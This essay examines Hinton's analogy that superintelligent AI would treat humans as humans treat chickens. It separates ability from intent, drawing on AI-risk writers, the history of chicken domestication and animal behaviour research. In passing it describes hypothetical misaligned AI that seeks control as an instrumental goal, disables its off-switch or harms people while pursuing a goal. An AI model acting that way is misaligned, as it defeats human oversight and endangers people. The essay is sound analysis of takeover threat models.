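# The human-to-chicken analogy for AI takeover, and whether a large intelligence gap implies an intent to control

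## What does the chicken analogy claim?

The chicken analogy is the claim that a superintelligent AI would be to humans what humans are to chickens. "Superintelligent" here means much better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. The comparison became famous through Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who worked for about fifty years on artificial neural networks, the technique behind current AI systems. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Earlier writers made similar comparisons with horses, rabbits and gorillas.

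People take two different claims from the chicken analogy. The capability claim is that humans could not stop a far smarter AI that wanted control. The intent claim is that a far smarter AI would want control. The two are hard to tell apart in the case of chickens, because humans are able to control chickens and also want to. But a person can easily think that humanity would be helpless against a superintelligence that wanted control and still see no particular reason to expect a superintelligence to want it.

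### Hinton's two remarks

When Time (2023) profiled Hinton for its list of the hundred most influential people in AI, he predicted that AI will "get smarter than us and take over", and said that anyone who wants to know what that feels like should "ask a chicken". This is an unconditional forecast of AI takeover, an outcome in which AI systems, against human wishes, hold the decisive power over humanity's future. Hinton gives no reason why smarter machines would want to take over, so a reader who knows only this line could fairly conclude that their greater intelligence is the reason.

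The other well-known use dates from June 2025, when Hinton appeared on Steven Bartlett's podcast The Diary of a CEO. The Singju Post published a transcript, *Godfather of AI* (2025). Just before Hinton used the analogy, Bartlett asked whether a superintelligence might trick nuclear powers into attacking one another. Hinton answered that it would have so many ways of getting rid of people that there was no point in speculating about them. He said people have to "prevent it ever wanting to", because nobody will be able to stop it "if it wants to". He added that people are not used to thinking about things smarter than themselves, and that to find out what life is like "when you're not the apex intelligence, ask a chicken".

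Here the chicken stands only for helplessness. Hinton asks for research on preventing AI from wanting control, and that research would be wasted effort if superior intelligence brought the wish for control with it.

The rest of the conversation fits this. Bartlett compares the intelligence gap to the one between him and his French bulldog, who has no idea where he goes in the morning, and Hinton agrees that it will be like that. Hinton then gives the example of a baby who controls its more intelligent mother because she cannot bear the sound of its crying. He also compares AI to a tiger cub, whose owner needs to be sure that it will never want to kill anyone when it grows up. Later he describes a dim chief executive with a brilliant assistant. In the good version she makes everything he suggests work, while in the bad version she wonders why they need him. The intelligence gap is the same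 in both versions, which differ only in what she wants.

Hinton often puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. He calls this a gut feeling, and is hopeful because researchers might find a way to build systems that never want to harm people. His estimate is hard to explain on the intent reading, because someone who expected superintelligence within a couple of decades, as Hinton did, and thought it both able and bound to take over would presumably give a much higher figure.

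Metacast's *Godfather of AI* (2025), another transcript of the episode, shows that the producers also used the chicken line in the opening trailer. There it follows Hinton's realisation that AI will one day get smarter than people, and the words "if it wants to" are missing. Listeners therefore heard something much closer to the 2023 forecast about half an hour before they heard the qualified version.

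But in a 2023 radio interview, included in KUNC's *The godfather of AI warns of AI possibly outperforming humans* (2023), Hinton warned that things smarter than people "might get bad motives and take control". He presented this as a possibility and named the motives separately from the intelligence, so it would be a mistake to conclude that he believed then that intelligence alone leads to takeover and changed his mind later. The line in Time is probably a shortened form of the same view, with the part about motives left out.

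### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument that a reader might take from the 2023 line looks like this:

1. Humans are far more intelligent than chickens.
2. Humans control chickens.
3. Humans control chickens because humans are far more intelligent.
4. A superintelligence would be as far above humans as humans are above chickens.
5. So a superintelligence would control humans.

Hardly anyone disputes premises 1 and 2. Premise 4 is about the size of an intelligence gap, meaning the difference between two parties in the ability to predict, plan and solve problems across many domains. It is a supposition about a machine that does not exist yet, and in the 2025 interview Hinton allowed that training on human data might somehow keep AI from getting much smarter than humans. Even if it does not, the word "because" in premise 3 is a problem for the argument.

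An argument by analogy starts from two cases that share some feature, notes a result in one of them, and infers the same result in the other. The inference works only if the shared feature produced the result in the original case. Suppose two neighbours own blue cars of the same model, and the fuel pump in one car fails. The other neighbour has reason to worry if a flaw in the model's design caused the failure, but not because the cars are the same colour.

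The chicken analogy compares the intelligence gap between humans and chickens to the gap between a far more intelligent AI and humans, and infers that the AI would control humans as humans control chickens. The gap explains much of how people control chickens. They can build fences, breed heavier birds and plan feed months ahead, and the chickens can't understand what is happening. But the gap doesn't explain why people keep chickens, which is mostly because they want eggs and meat. People could surely farm wrens too, since the intelligence gap is about as wide, but they have no use for them. Wanting chickens doesn't come from intelligence either. A fox wants them as much as a farmer does, though the farmer is better at getting them.

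So the argument is missing a premise, which belongs somewhere between 4 and 5:

- A superintelligence would want control over humans, either for its own sake or for the sake of something else.

With this premise added, and granting that the gap gives the superintelligence the means, the conclusion follows. Without it, the argument shows at most that if a superintelligence wanted control over humans, humans could not stop it. That is the capability reading, and it is what Hinton said in 2025. People who hold the intent reading hope to derive the missing premise from the chicken case too, but the case gives it little support. It involves only one very intelligent species, which had its own appetites and used its intelligence to satisfy them. Whether an AI would have goals that control over humans would serve depends on the AI.

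Here, a system "wants" an outcome if its actions steer towards it, whether or not the system has feelings. A chess program wants to win in this sense. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, gives the example of a machine whose final goal is to fetch coffee. Disabling its off-switch becomes an instrumental goal, because the machine can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off.

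The missing premise could therefore be true in two ways. An AI might have a drive to dominate, meaning that it wants power over others for its own sake. The computer scientist Yann LeCun rejects this idea, replying that intelligence brings no desire to dominate. Or an AI might seek power only as a means to something else. In either case the AI would almost certainly be misaligned, meaning that the goals it acts on differ from those its makers or users intended, since few people intend to hand over the future of humanity.

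Hinton's own argument for the missing premise is instrumental and does not rely on the chicken analogy. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, quotes him describing "get more control" as a subgoal that helps with almost all goals, an idea that researchers call instrumental convergence. Hinton still makes this point in Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, where he says that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people".

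In a milder form of the intent reading, the intelligence gap produces neglect instead of ambition. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) illustrates this with pigs. People farm pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they "seek to enslave" the species, so the danger from superintelligence is indifference, not malevolence. That seems right, and it is a useful corrective to films about vengeful robots. But the paper also claims that the wider the gap is, the more indifferent superintelligent beings may be towards humans. The farm is weak evidence for this. Pablo the bulldog is about as far below Bartlett in intelligence as a pig is below a pig farmer, yet Pablo presumably has a much better life, because people want different things from bulldogs and pigs.

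Some writers on AI risk do separate motive from ability. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. One, about motive, is that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. The next, about ability, is that this power-seeking will grow until it disempowers more or less all of humanity. A reader can accept either premise and doubt the other. Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability and estimated about a 5 percent chance that all six are true. He raised that estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022.

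He also considers a version of the species comparison that uses chimpanzees. In this version, the fate of chimpanzees is in human hands because of human intelligence, not strength. He calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight", since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. This objection is separate from the one about motive. It also applies to the capability reading, because the chimpanzees' greater intelligence gave them no general power over mice.

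The two readings also appear as separate arguments in debates about AI risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences in opinion on the subject, breaks speakers' arguments into chains of steps. One argument, which the study traces to 12 speakers, begins with AI systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare and ends with those systems displacing humanity. Another, from 4 speakers, starts from the intelligence gap. It holds that a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent beings, so humans cannot control it or bargain with it, and the imbalance exposes them to manipulation and abuse. This is the same argument as the chicken analogy, made without the comparison to chickens. Every step but the last is about what the AI could do, and the last is only that humans are exposed to abuse, which doesn't mean the AI would abuse them. To conclude that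 it would, a speaker has to add the misaligned goals from the first argument.

### Horses, rabbits and gorillas

Comparisons of this sort are more than 160 years old, and the people who made them did not all expect the same thing. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, Samuel Butler argued that humans were creating their own successors by improving their machines every day. In time, he wrote, man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected this to be fairly pleasant. The machines would treat people kindly because they would need them for food, repairs and reproduction, and they would be untroubled by avarice, jealousy or ambition.

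The machines would still hold "the real supremacy over the world". They would gain it without wanting anything, because humans find machines useful, build more of them, and spend more and more of their working lives tending them. The letter is therefore an odd precursor to the chicken analogy, since Butler predicts the loss of control without giving the machines a motive. Their kindness would last only as long as they needed people in order to reproduce, and Butler conceded that they might eventually manage without. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine, though it is hard to tell how seriously he meant this. In *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which he reworked the material, a character complains that many people seem ready to accept such a "dishonourable" future because they would probably be better off in it.

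In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that humans would not control superintelligent machines, but he left open how the machines would treat people. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Such a machine would be no more a tool of humankind than humans are the tools of "rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". Human extinction was one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening. "Think of the different ways we relate to animals", he suggested, though he considered some of the cruder physical abuses implausible. He could also imagine minds of roughly human ability serving as components of larger systems.

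To argue that humans could not confine such a machine, Vinge asks readers to imagine being locked in their houses, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, he says, they could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. This is quite a persuasive illustration of what a large gap in speed makes possible. But the prisoner is a human being who wants to get out, and Vinge does not argue that a machine would want the same. Elsewhere in the essay he leaves more room for choice, citing a rule from the mathematician I. J. Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Such a rule would be pointless if a gap in intelligence already fixed how the stronger party behaves.

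Russell's version of the analogy uses gorillas. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what humans "deign to allow". Russell's "gorilla problem" asks whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. He acknowledges that the comparison establishes little by itself. It makes people uneasy, and a takeover is logically possible, but if there were nothing more to go on, the only plausible response would be to try to ban the research, which he thinks is neither desirable nor likely to succeed. He wants to know why making AI better might turn out badly.

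Russell's reason is misalignment, which he illustrates with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that, including his food and family. In Russell's modern equivalent, someone asks a superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as fast as possible, and it induces tumours in every living person so that it can run the trials in parallel. The system does not aim to rule anyone, and Russell says he does not expect people to build machines to take over the world. His claim, like Hinton's in 2025, is conditional: if a person and a superintelligent machine have conflicting goals, the machine's goals prevail. Gorillas suit this argument well, because humans never set out to rule them and harmed them mostly while pursuing other goals. The chicken analogy is harder to separate from motive, because humans keep chickens on purpose.

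## What did humans do to chickens, and why?

Humans keep chickens on purpose today, but the relationship probably began without a plan. In *The biocultural origins and dispersal of domestic chickens*, Peters, Lebrasseur and colleagues (2022) checked reports of chicken remains from more than 600 archaeological sites in 89 countries and rejected many of the oldest claims. Bones from northern China that earlier researchers had identified as chickens and dated to at least 8,000 years ago turned out to be from pheasants. The oldest bones that the team accepts as clearly domestic come from Ban Non Wat, a farming settlement in Thailand, and date from about 1650 to 1250 BC, which is late for a farm animal. The 2026 paper *Ancient DNA unravels the history of chickens in the Baltic Sea region* still gives the Ban Non Wat bones as the earliest secure find.

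The evidence from Ban Non Wat is circumstantial but fairly good. More than 95 percent of the bird bones there belong to the chicken's genus, although the inhabitants had plenty of other birds to hunt, and an unusually large share come from young birds. Around 1000 BC, people there also placed chickens in human graves, beside pigs and dogs.

The chicken's main wild ancestor is the red junglefowl, a seed-eating forest bird that roosts in trees. Peters and colleagues think that farming drew it to people. Early farmers in the region grew rain-fed rice and millet. They cleared forest, planted a field for a while and then left it fallow, and the scrub that grew back suited junglefowl better than the old forest had. Villages also had spilled grain, kitchen scraps and the insects that gather around pigs and cattle. With so much food, birds could raise bigger broods, and cocks that tolerated close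 neighbours did better than those that fought for territory. After enough generations, the birds were living in the villages.

This argument rests mainly on timing. Chickens and rain-fed rice appear together in Thailand, and chickens and cereals later spread together through much of Asia and parts of Africa. Rice alone was apparently not enough. Neolithic farmers in the wetlands of Vietnam also grew it, but archaeologists have found only the wetland birds they hunted there, and no chickens. But a match in timing can't prove a cause, and bird bones from the region are scarce, so new excavations could change this conclusion.

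If the account is right, nobody set out to control junglefowl. The birds came for grain that people were growing for themselves, and ended up depending on it. Butler imagined humans becoming dependent on machines in much the same way, without any ambition on the machines' part. But dependence doesn't explain what people later did with the birds.

### What people wanted from them

Europeans usually didn't keep chickens for food at first, and for several centuries they seem hardly to have eaten them. In *Redefining the timing and circumstances of the chicken's introduction to Europe*, Best, Doherty and colleagues (2022) radiocarbon-dated 23 bones that archaeologists had taken for early chickens. Only five were as old as the layers excavators found them in, because small bones move easily through soil. Four were from birds that lived after 1950. The corrected dates place the arrival of chickens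 in Europe in the first millennium BC.

In Iron Age Britain people buried chickens whole and one at a time. The skeletons have no butchery marks and often come from older birds. A cockerel from Houghton Down in southern England had spurs long enough to suggest that it was over two years old. A hen from Weston Down had broken a leg that healed well, perhaps because somebody looked after her. Julius Caesar wrote that the Britons thought it wrong to eat hare, chicken or goose, and that they kept these animals for pleasure.

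Best and colleagues estimate that 700 to 800 years passed in Britain between the arrival of chickens and their acceptance as food. Italy and the Levant show similar delays. The burials may look more typical than they were, since researchers have tended to date complete skeletons rather than stray bones. But the written evidence and the lack of butchery marks also suggest that people did not eat chickens at first.

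People found other uses for the birds in the meantime. Around the time of the Roman conquest, Britons began to bury them with the dead, often cockerels with men and hens with women, possibly as guides for the soul. Worshippers at a temple in Uley, Gloucestershire, sacrificed large numbers of cockerels to the god Mercury. Historians have suggested that people farther east used chickens for cockfighting, divination and display before farming them for food.

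Eggs may have changed this. Peters, Richter and colleagues (2024), in *Archaeological and molecular evidence for ancient chickens in Central Asia*, found chicken eggshell at many sites along the Silk Road, dating from about 400 BC into the Middle Ages. A wild junglefowl lays one clutch of fewer than six eggs a year. Shell in so many layers of soil suggests that these hens laid for much of the year, and the researchers propose that chickens spread so fast in the last centuries BC because they laid more eggs. That guess is plausible, but eggshell can't show how many eggs a hen laid.

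All these uses require some control over chickens. A cockfighter has to pen and breed birds, and a temple needs a supply of cockerels for its festivals. But people can do this without ill will towards chickens or a wish to rule them. They wanted eggs, meat, a spectacle or a god's favour, and control was only an instrumental goal.

### Thirty-two billion birds

People now keep chickens almost entirely for food. According to *Global Poultry Feed Protein Sources*, the number of chickens alive rose from 14.8 billion in 2000 to 32.2 billion in 2024, or about four for every person. People kill more than twice as many chickens in a year as are alive at any one time, because chickens raised for meat live only about six weeks on average. Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day?* (2023) gives 73.8 billion for 2021, or 202 million a day. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization,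 whose statistics underlie all these figures, counted about 76 billion in 2023. For 2024, Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) reports 87.9 billion land animals of all kinds, with chickens by far the largest share.

These totals are uncertain, and they leave out the day-old male chicks that hatcheries kill, about 7 billion a year according to *Defining a Farmed Animal*. Hatcheries kill them because males of the egg-laying breeds lay no eggs and put on too little meat to be worth feeding.

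The birds have also changed. *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* dates the modern industry to the 1945 launch of the "Chicken of Tomorrow" competition, whose winners became the parents of the first commercial meat hybrids. A chicken took 10 to 12 weeks to reach market weight in the 1950s and now takes five or six.

Martin Zuidhof, a poultry scientist at the University of Alberta, and his team measured the change by raising 180 chicks from each of three strains in the same conditions and on the same feed. Two strains came from flocks that researchers had kept without further selection since 1957 and 1978, so they represented the chickens of those years. The third was a commercial meat strain from 2005. After 56 days, the 1957 birds weighed 905 grams on average, the 1978 birds 1,808 grams and the 2005 birds 4,202 grams. The feed followed recommendations for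 the modern strain, which may have helped it a little, but that can hardly explain a more than fourfold difference. The 2005 birds also needed a third as much feed as the 1957 birds for each gram of breast meat.

Breeders achieved this by choosing the best birds of each generation as parents, which works quickly when one hen can have 120 offspring a year. Extra muscle needs more oxygen and blood. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* describes how this can overload the right side of the heart in susceptible birds, though the review also warns against concluding that fast growth inevitably leads to heart failure. Breeders wanted cheap meat and were not trying to cause heart trouble. Early on, they selected mainly for traits that were easy to measure and worth money.

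### Other animals on the far side of the gap

Humans are far more intelligent than every other animal, and what they do to those animals varies a great deal.

| Animal | What people mostly want | What usually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens | Meat and eggs | People breed them by the billion and kill them young |
| Gorillas | The land, timber and minerals where they live | They lose their forest, and hunters kill some of them |
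| Ants | Nothing | People ignore them unless they get into the kitchen |
| Dogs and cats | Company | People feed and shelter them, and decide whether they breed |
| Rats and other pests | To be rid of them | People trap and poison them |

The size of the intelligence gap doesn't explain how these animals fare with people. Gorillas are probably the cleverest animals in the table, yet their species are in much more danger than dogs. Ants are the least clever, and most of them are never harmed by a person. What people want from an animal, or from the place where it lives, is a much better guide.

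Brown rats show this within a single species. People poison them in sewers, breed them for laboratories and keep them as pets, though pet rats are not noticeably smarter than sewer rats. Mountain gorillas are another case. Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo protect them, partly for the money tourists bring, and their numbers have recovered to more than a thousand, while most other gorillas have continued to decline.

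But the table is more reassuring about kindness than about control. The owner of a well-loved dog decides when it eats, whether it has puppies and often when it dies. If an AI kept people as comfortably as that, and they had not agreed to it, it would still be an AI takeover. So dogs are a counterexample to the idea that a large intelligence gap leads to cruelty, but not to the idea that it leads to control. A counterexample to the second idea would have to be an animal that people mostly leave alone, such as an ant or a wren.

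### When people change their minds about chickens

A cleaner comparison is between people who want different things from chickens. The Iron Age Britons who buried their hens whole were about as far above a chicken in intelligence as the shoppers who now buy chicken pieces. *Insights into the mitochondrial DNA genetic diversity and affinities of village chickens* mentions that the Huaulu of eastern Indonesia are forbidden to kill or eat chickens because they regard them as "quasi-human". Chicken is nevertheless the most common meat in Indonesia.

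Religion has produced the same effect on a larger scale. Jains believe it is wrong to harm any animal, and most eat no meat. In 675 the Japanese emperor Tenmu, a patron of Buddhism, forbade his subjects to eat cattle, horses, dogs, monkeys or chickens for about half of each year. None of these people thought chickens were their intellectual equals, but they had other reasons to leave them alone.

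Laws can also improve how hens are treated. In 1999 the European Union adopted a ban on battery cages, bare wire cages that typically gave each laying hen less floor space than a sheet of A4 paper. The ban took full effect in 2012. It came about because enough Europeans cared how hens lived, not because hens had become more intelligent. The reform was modest, since farmers could still use somewhat larger cages with a nest and a perch. Many people who want hens to have better lives also want cheap eggs. In 2021 the European Commission promised that by 2023 it would propose ending the use of cages altogether, but it missed that deadline.

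Someone who gives the gap more weight could reply that the long-run trend has been terrible for chickens. People now have genetics, heated sheds and industrial slaughterhouses, though their brains may be much the same as in the Iron Age. If the gap is measured by what each side can do, it has grown enormously, and most chickens live worse as a result.

A larger gap in ability seems to magnify the effect of whatever the stronger side already wants. People in 1900 presumably wanted cheap chicken too, but could not have nearly as much of it. Greater ability let their descendants act on the same wish on a vast scale, but it did not create the wish. Hobbyists who breed chickens for shows also use selection, but they use it to produce birds with crests and feathered feet.

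### Farming or extinction?

Chickens are an odd analogy for Hinton's fear that AI will wipe out humanity, because they are among the most numerous birds on Earth and owe their numbers to people. If the analogy held literally, a superintelligence would breed humans in great numbers, alter their bodies to suit its purposes and kill them when it was convenient. Such exploitation differs from extinction in almost every practical respect, but it may be no better. Junglefowl have been extremely successful if measured by their number of descendants, but most of those descendants live for six weeks in a crowded shed. Some people would reasonably prefer human extinction to a future in which humans lived like that.

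Exploitation lasts only as long as the stronger side has a use for the weaker one. For example, farmers and hauliers in the United States kept about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s. Tractors and lorries then took over the work, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. People stopped breeding them because the animals had to be fed even when there was no work for them, not out of hostility.

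Being useful to humans does not guarantee a species' survival. North Americans ate passenger pigeons in huge quantities in the nineteenth century, when the birds still numbered in the billions. Shooting wild pigeons was cheaper than raising them, and no single hunter had a reason to stop. The last one died in a Cincinnati zoo in 1914. Chickens have not died out because people breed them for food.

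Hatcheries in the egg industry keep the female chicks and kill the males within a day or so, although the two are equally intelligent and helpless. They do this because the females will lay eggs, while the males would cost more to feed than they would bring in. For someone worried that AI will cause human extinction, the male chicks are a closer parallel than the hens.

### Would an AI have any use for people?

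Some people hope that a superintelligence would find humans worth keeping as trading partners. A common retort is that humans do not trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), an AI forecasting researcher, examined this retort and concluded that it is mostly wrong about ants. She takes it to mean that humans are so much bigger and cleverer than ants that ants have nothing to offer, and that people could take anything ants did have.

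Grace replies that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning places that people can't reach or keeping other insects off crops. A homeowner might gladly put out honey in the garden if the ants would leave the house in return. But people can't tell ants what they want or what they would pay, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. An AI could talk to people, and people can understand and keep agreements, so the main reason humans don't trade with ants would not apply.

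This is a good answer to the retort as people usually make it. The economic principle of comparative advantage also supports it up to a point. Under this principle, two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary may still hire one, because typing takes time she could spend on surgery. By the same reasoning, an AI that was better than humans at every task could still gain by leaving some tasks to them.

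But the principle shows only that trade is better than no dealings at all, not that it is better than taking. Suppose the land and energy that support one person could instead run machines producing goods worth 10 a day, while the person's own work is worth 3. If the AI has to respect the person's property, it gains by buying the work for less than 3. If it can take the land without consequences, it can choose between 10 from the machines and at most 3 from the person. An AI that cared only about output would choose the machines, much as people did when they replaced horses.

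The ability to talk does not change these numbers. Slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved, and many still took their work by force. Weaker trading partners usually get their protection from a law, an ally, the ability to refuse, or some decency on the other side. Grace has shown that trade with AI would face one fewer obstacle than trade with ants. That counts against the ant comparison, but a hopeful conclusion also requires one of those protections.

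Some people who discussed her essay objected that an AI strong enough to take control would also be strong enough to do without humans, since the human body is unlikely to be the best machine for an AI's purposes. Others answered that AI systems depend on people for practically everything, including chips, electricity and repairs, and that nobody has explained how this dependence would end. Both sides could be right about different periods. An AI that gained control before it could replace human workers would have a strong reason to keep them alive and working, which it would lack if it gained control later. Only in the earlier period would the comparison with farmed chickens fit.

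In the long run, the sceptics seem to have the stronger argument. A person needs about two decades of food, shelter and education before starting skilled work, while a developer can copy an AI system as soon as there is a computer to run it on. Some goals, such as curiosity about humans, would give an AI a lasting use for them. Russell's imaginary cancer machine also has a use for people, as trial subjects, but they would be better off without it. An AI might also simply care about people, depending on how its makers trained it.

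A superintelligence that had no use for humans might leave them alone or might harm them. People have no use for most ants and do most of them no harm. The ants they kill are usually living where somebody wants to build, or have got into somebody's food. Humans could be in an AI's way much more often than ants are in people's way, because humans need land and energy and might try to switch the AI off.

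## Does greater intelligence bring a desire to dominate?

A drive to dominate that came with intelligence would supply the premise missing from the argument from chickens. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has long denied that intelligence brings such a drive. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador explained why in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019.

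They argue that intelligence by itself does not create a drive to dominate, any more "than horns do". They define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. This ability does not determine what the goal is. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which built a survival instinct into even the simplest of them. Intelligence also helped humanity's often violent primate ancestors rise in rank and have more offspring. People are therefore used to seeing intelligence and dominance together and easily mistake one for the other. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they did not need a survival instinct, and their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

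The comparison with horns is better than it looks. A biologist who finds big horns on an unfamiliar animal can reasonably guess that it fights, because horns take a lot of energy to grow and evolution seldom produces them without a use. The guess is worthless if a farmer glued the horns on. Similarly, a wild primate's intelligence is evidence of something about its ancestors' struggles, while a machine's intelligence shows only that engineers found a way to produce it.

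The psychologist Steven Pinker had already made much the same case in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), where he wrote, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He accused those who predict AI tyranny of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He thought it telling that few of them imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

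A longer version, Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, comes from Pinker's 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* and effectively answers the chicken analogy without naming it. Pinker writes that one might as well worry that jet planes will swoop down and seize cattle because they now fly better than eagles.

Pinker's comparison with a jet is somewhat weak, since a jet has no goals and an AI agent steers towards outcomes. His other example is stronger. The shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner* use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for humans to eat, so they are roughly like chickens designed to suit a farmer. Pinker says that a designed AI could "just as easily" think like a shmoo. It seems right that an AI could think this way, but "just as easily" is a claim about what engineers are likely to end up with, and he gives no argument for it.

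Zador and LeCun's argument has a similar gap. Evolution gave some animals a drive to dominate, but AI might acquire one in another way. Today's language models first learn by predicting enormous amounts of text. All of that text ultimately comes from humans, who are evolved primates, and a good deal of it is about people who want power. The absence of natural selection removes one reason to expect the drive in AI, but it doesn't show that AI will lack it.

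### Elephants, apes and hens

If intelligence produced a drive to dominate, the drive should be stronger in more intelligent species. Zador and LeCun offer elephants and orangutans as counterexamples. Female Asian elephants, they say, live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, though the males often fight for dominance.

In 2017 the biologist Shermin de Silva and two colleagues compared female wild Asian elephants in Sri Lanka with female African savannah elephants in Kenya. The African females had a clear hierarchy, with older animals generally ranked above younger ones. The Asian females seldom contested rank, and the team found no clear hierarchy among them. Nobody has shown that one species is much more intelligent than the other. The researchers suggested that the Asian elephants had less to compete over because their food was more plentiful and predictable. The comparison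 is more useful than the Asian elephants alone, because a reader who knew only about the African elephants might conclude that intelligence does bring a desire to dominate.

Orangutans live mostly alone, but this doesn't rule out contests for dominance. Zador and LeCun acknowledge that the males sometimes fight over females. Adult males can injure each other badly, and in Borneo in 2014 researchers saw a young female and a male companion attack an older female, who died of her wounds. Such killings by females seem to be very rare. Still, LeCun overstated the case when he said in a later social media post that orangutans have no drive to dominate because they are not a social species.

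Chimpanzees and bonobos are a cleaner comparison, because they are each other's closest relatives and do about equally well on tests of intelligence. Bonobos tend to be better at some social tasks and chimpanzees at using tools. Male chimpanzees form alliances to gain rank, dominate the females and sometimes kill their neighbours. In 2014, Michael Wilson and colleagues reported 152 killings that researchers had seen, inferred or suspected in 18 chimpanzee communities, and one suspected killing in four bonobo communities. Bonobo females often form alliances against males. Martin Surbeck and colleagues reported in 2025 that females in six wild bonobo communities won about 60 percent of their conflicts with males.

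But bonobos care about rank too. Maud Mouginot and colleagues reported in 2024 that male bonobos at one site in the Democratic Republic of the Congo behaved aggressively nearly three times as often as male chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania, though with less serious results. So the contrast shows that two equally clever apes can compete in very different ways, not that one of them has given up competing.

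Chickens compete for rank despite their limited intelligence. The phrase "pecking order" comes from the Norwegian zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, who found in the early 1920s that each hen in a flock knows which birds she may peck and which may peck her. Paper wasps, whose brains are smaller than a grain of rice, also fight over rank. Dominance may well matter more to a flock of hens than to a herd of Asian elephants. In the chicken analogy, then, the less intelligent party already has a drive to dominate, but that drive has not given chickens control over people.

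Zador and LeCun also suggest that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. This is the weakest of their biological claims. Female spotted hyenas outrank the adult males that join their clans, although those males have more testosterone. In people, Shawn Geniole and colleagues combined the available studies in 2020 and found a very weak correlation between a person's usual testosterone level and aggression, about 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. Aggression is also a poor measure of dominance-seeking, since many people pursue power without being aggressive. But Zador and LeCun's argument doesn't depend on testosterone. They need only the claim that intelligence does not create the drive to dominate, and the hens and wasps at least show that the drive can exist with very little intelligence.

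### Clever people and powerful people

LeCun thinks that, even among humans, "intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate", as he told the Financial Times in October 2023, according to Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023). If the smartest humans wanted to dominate others, he said, Albert Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful. In a post summarised in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he adds that the urge to dominate varies from person to person and that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become its boss.

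These remarks don't distinguish between wanting power and obtaining it. Many people want power and never get any, so Einstein could have wanted it even though he had little. Better evidence that he didn't is that he turned down Israel's presidency in 1952, though the post was largely ceremonial.

Research on obtaining power is mild evidence against LeCun's view. Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies pooled 151 samples in 2004 and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. It rose to 0.27 when they corrected for people in such studies often varying less in intelligence than the general population. Some of the studies looked at who became a leader, and others at how well leaders did. Even at 0.27, intelligence accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in leadership.

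More intelligence may not always help a leader. John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Keith Simonton (2017) gave an intelligence test to 379 mid-level managers and asked people who worked with them to rate their leadership. Ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. One explanation is that people have trouble following a leader whose thinking is too different from their own. Extending this curve to a superintelligence would be a mistake, because the study measured how managers looked to their colleagues, and a system that took control against people's wishes would not need good ratings.

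Evidence from Sweden fits Zador and LeCun's remark that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer matched company records to the cognitive tests that Swedish men took for military service. The typical head of a large company had scored in roughly the top sixth, so hundreds of thousands of Swedish men must have scored higher and never run a large company.

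Wanting power is harder to measure. The closest trait psychologists have studied at length is social dominance orientation, a preference for a society in which some groups stand above others. It overlaps with a broader group of what psychologists call right-wing attitudes. Emma Onraet and colleagues (2015) pooled 67 studies of these attitudes, covering 84,017 people, and found a correlation of −0.20 with cognitive ability, so people who did better on the tests were slightly less inclined to hold them. That figure is for the whole group of attitudes, not social dominance orientation alone.

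Approving of hierarchy is also different from wanting power for oneself. Someone may approve of hierarchy and be content near the bottom of it, while a committed egalitarian may badly want to be prime minister. The direct evidence on intelligence and the desire for power is too thin to support the claim that they have "absolutely nothing to do with" each other. But it shows no sign of the strong positive link that the intent reading would require. It also covers only the narrow range of ability among people, so anyone who expects such a link to appear at much higher levels has to explain why.

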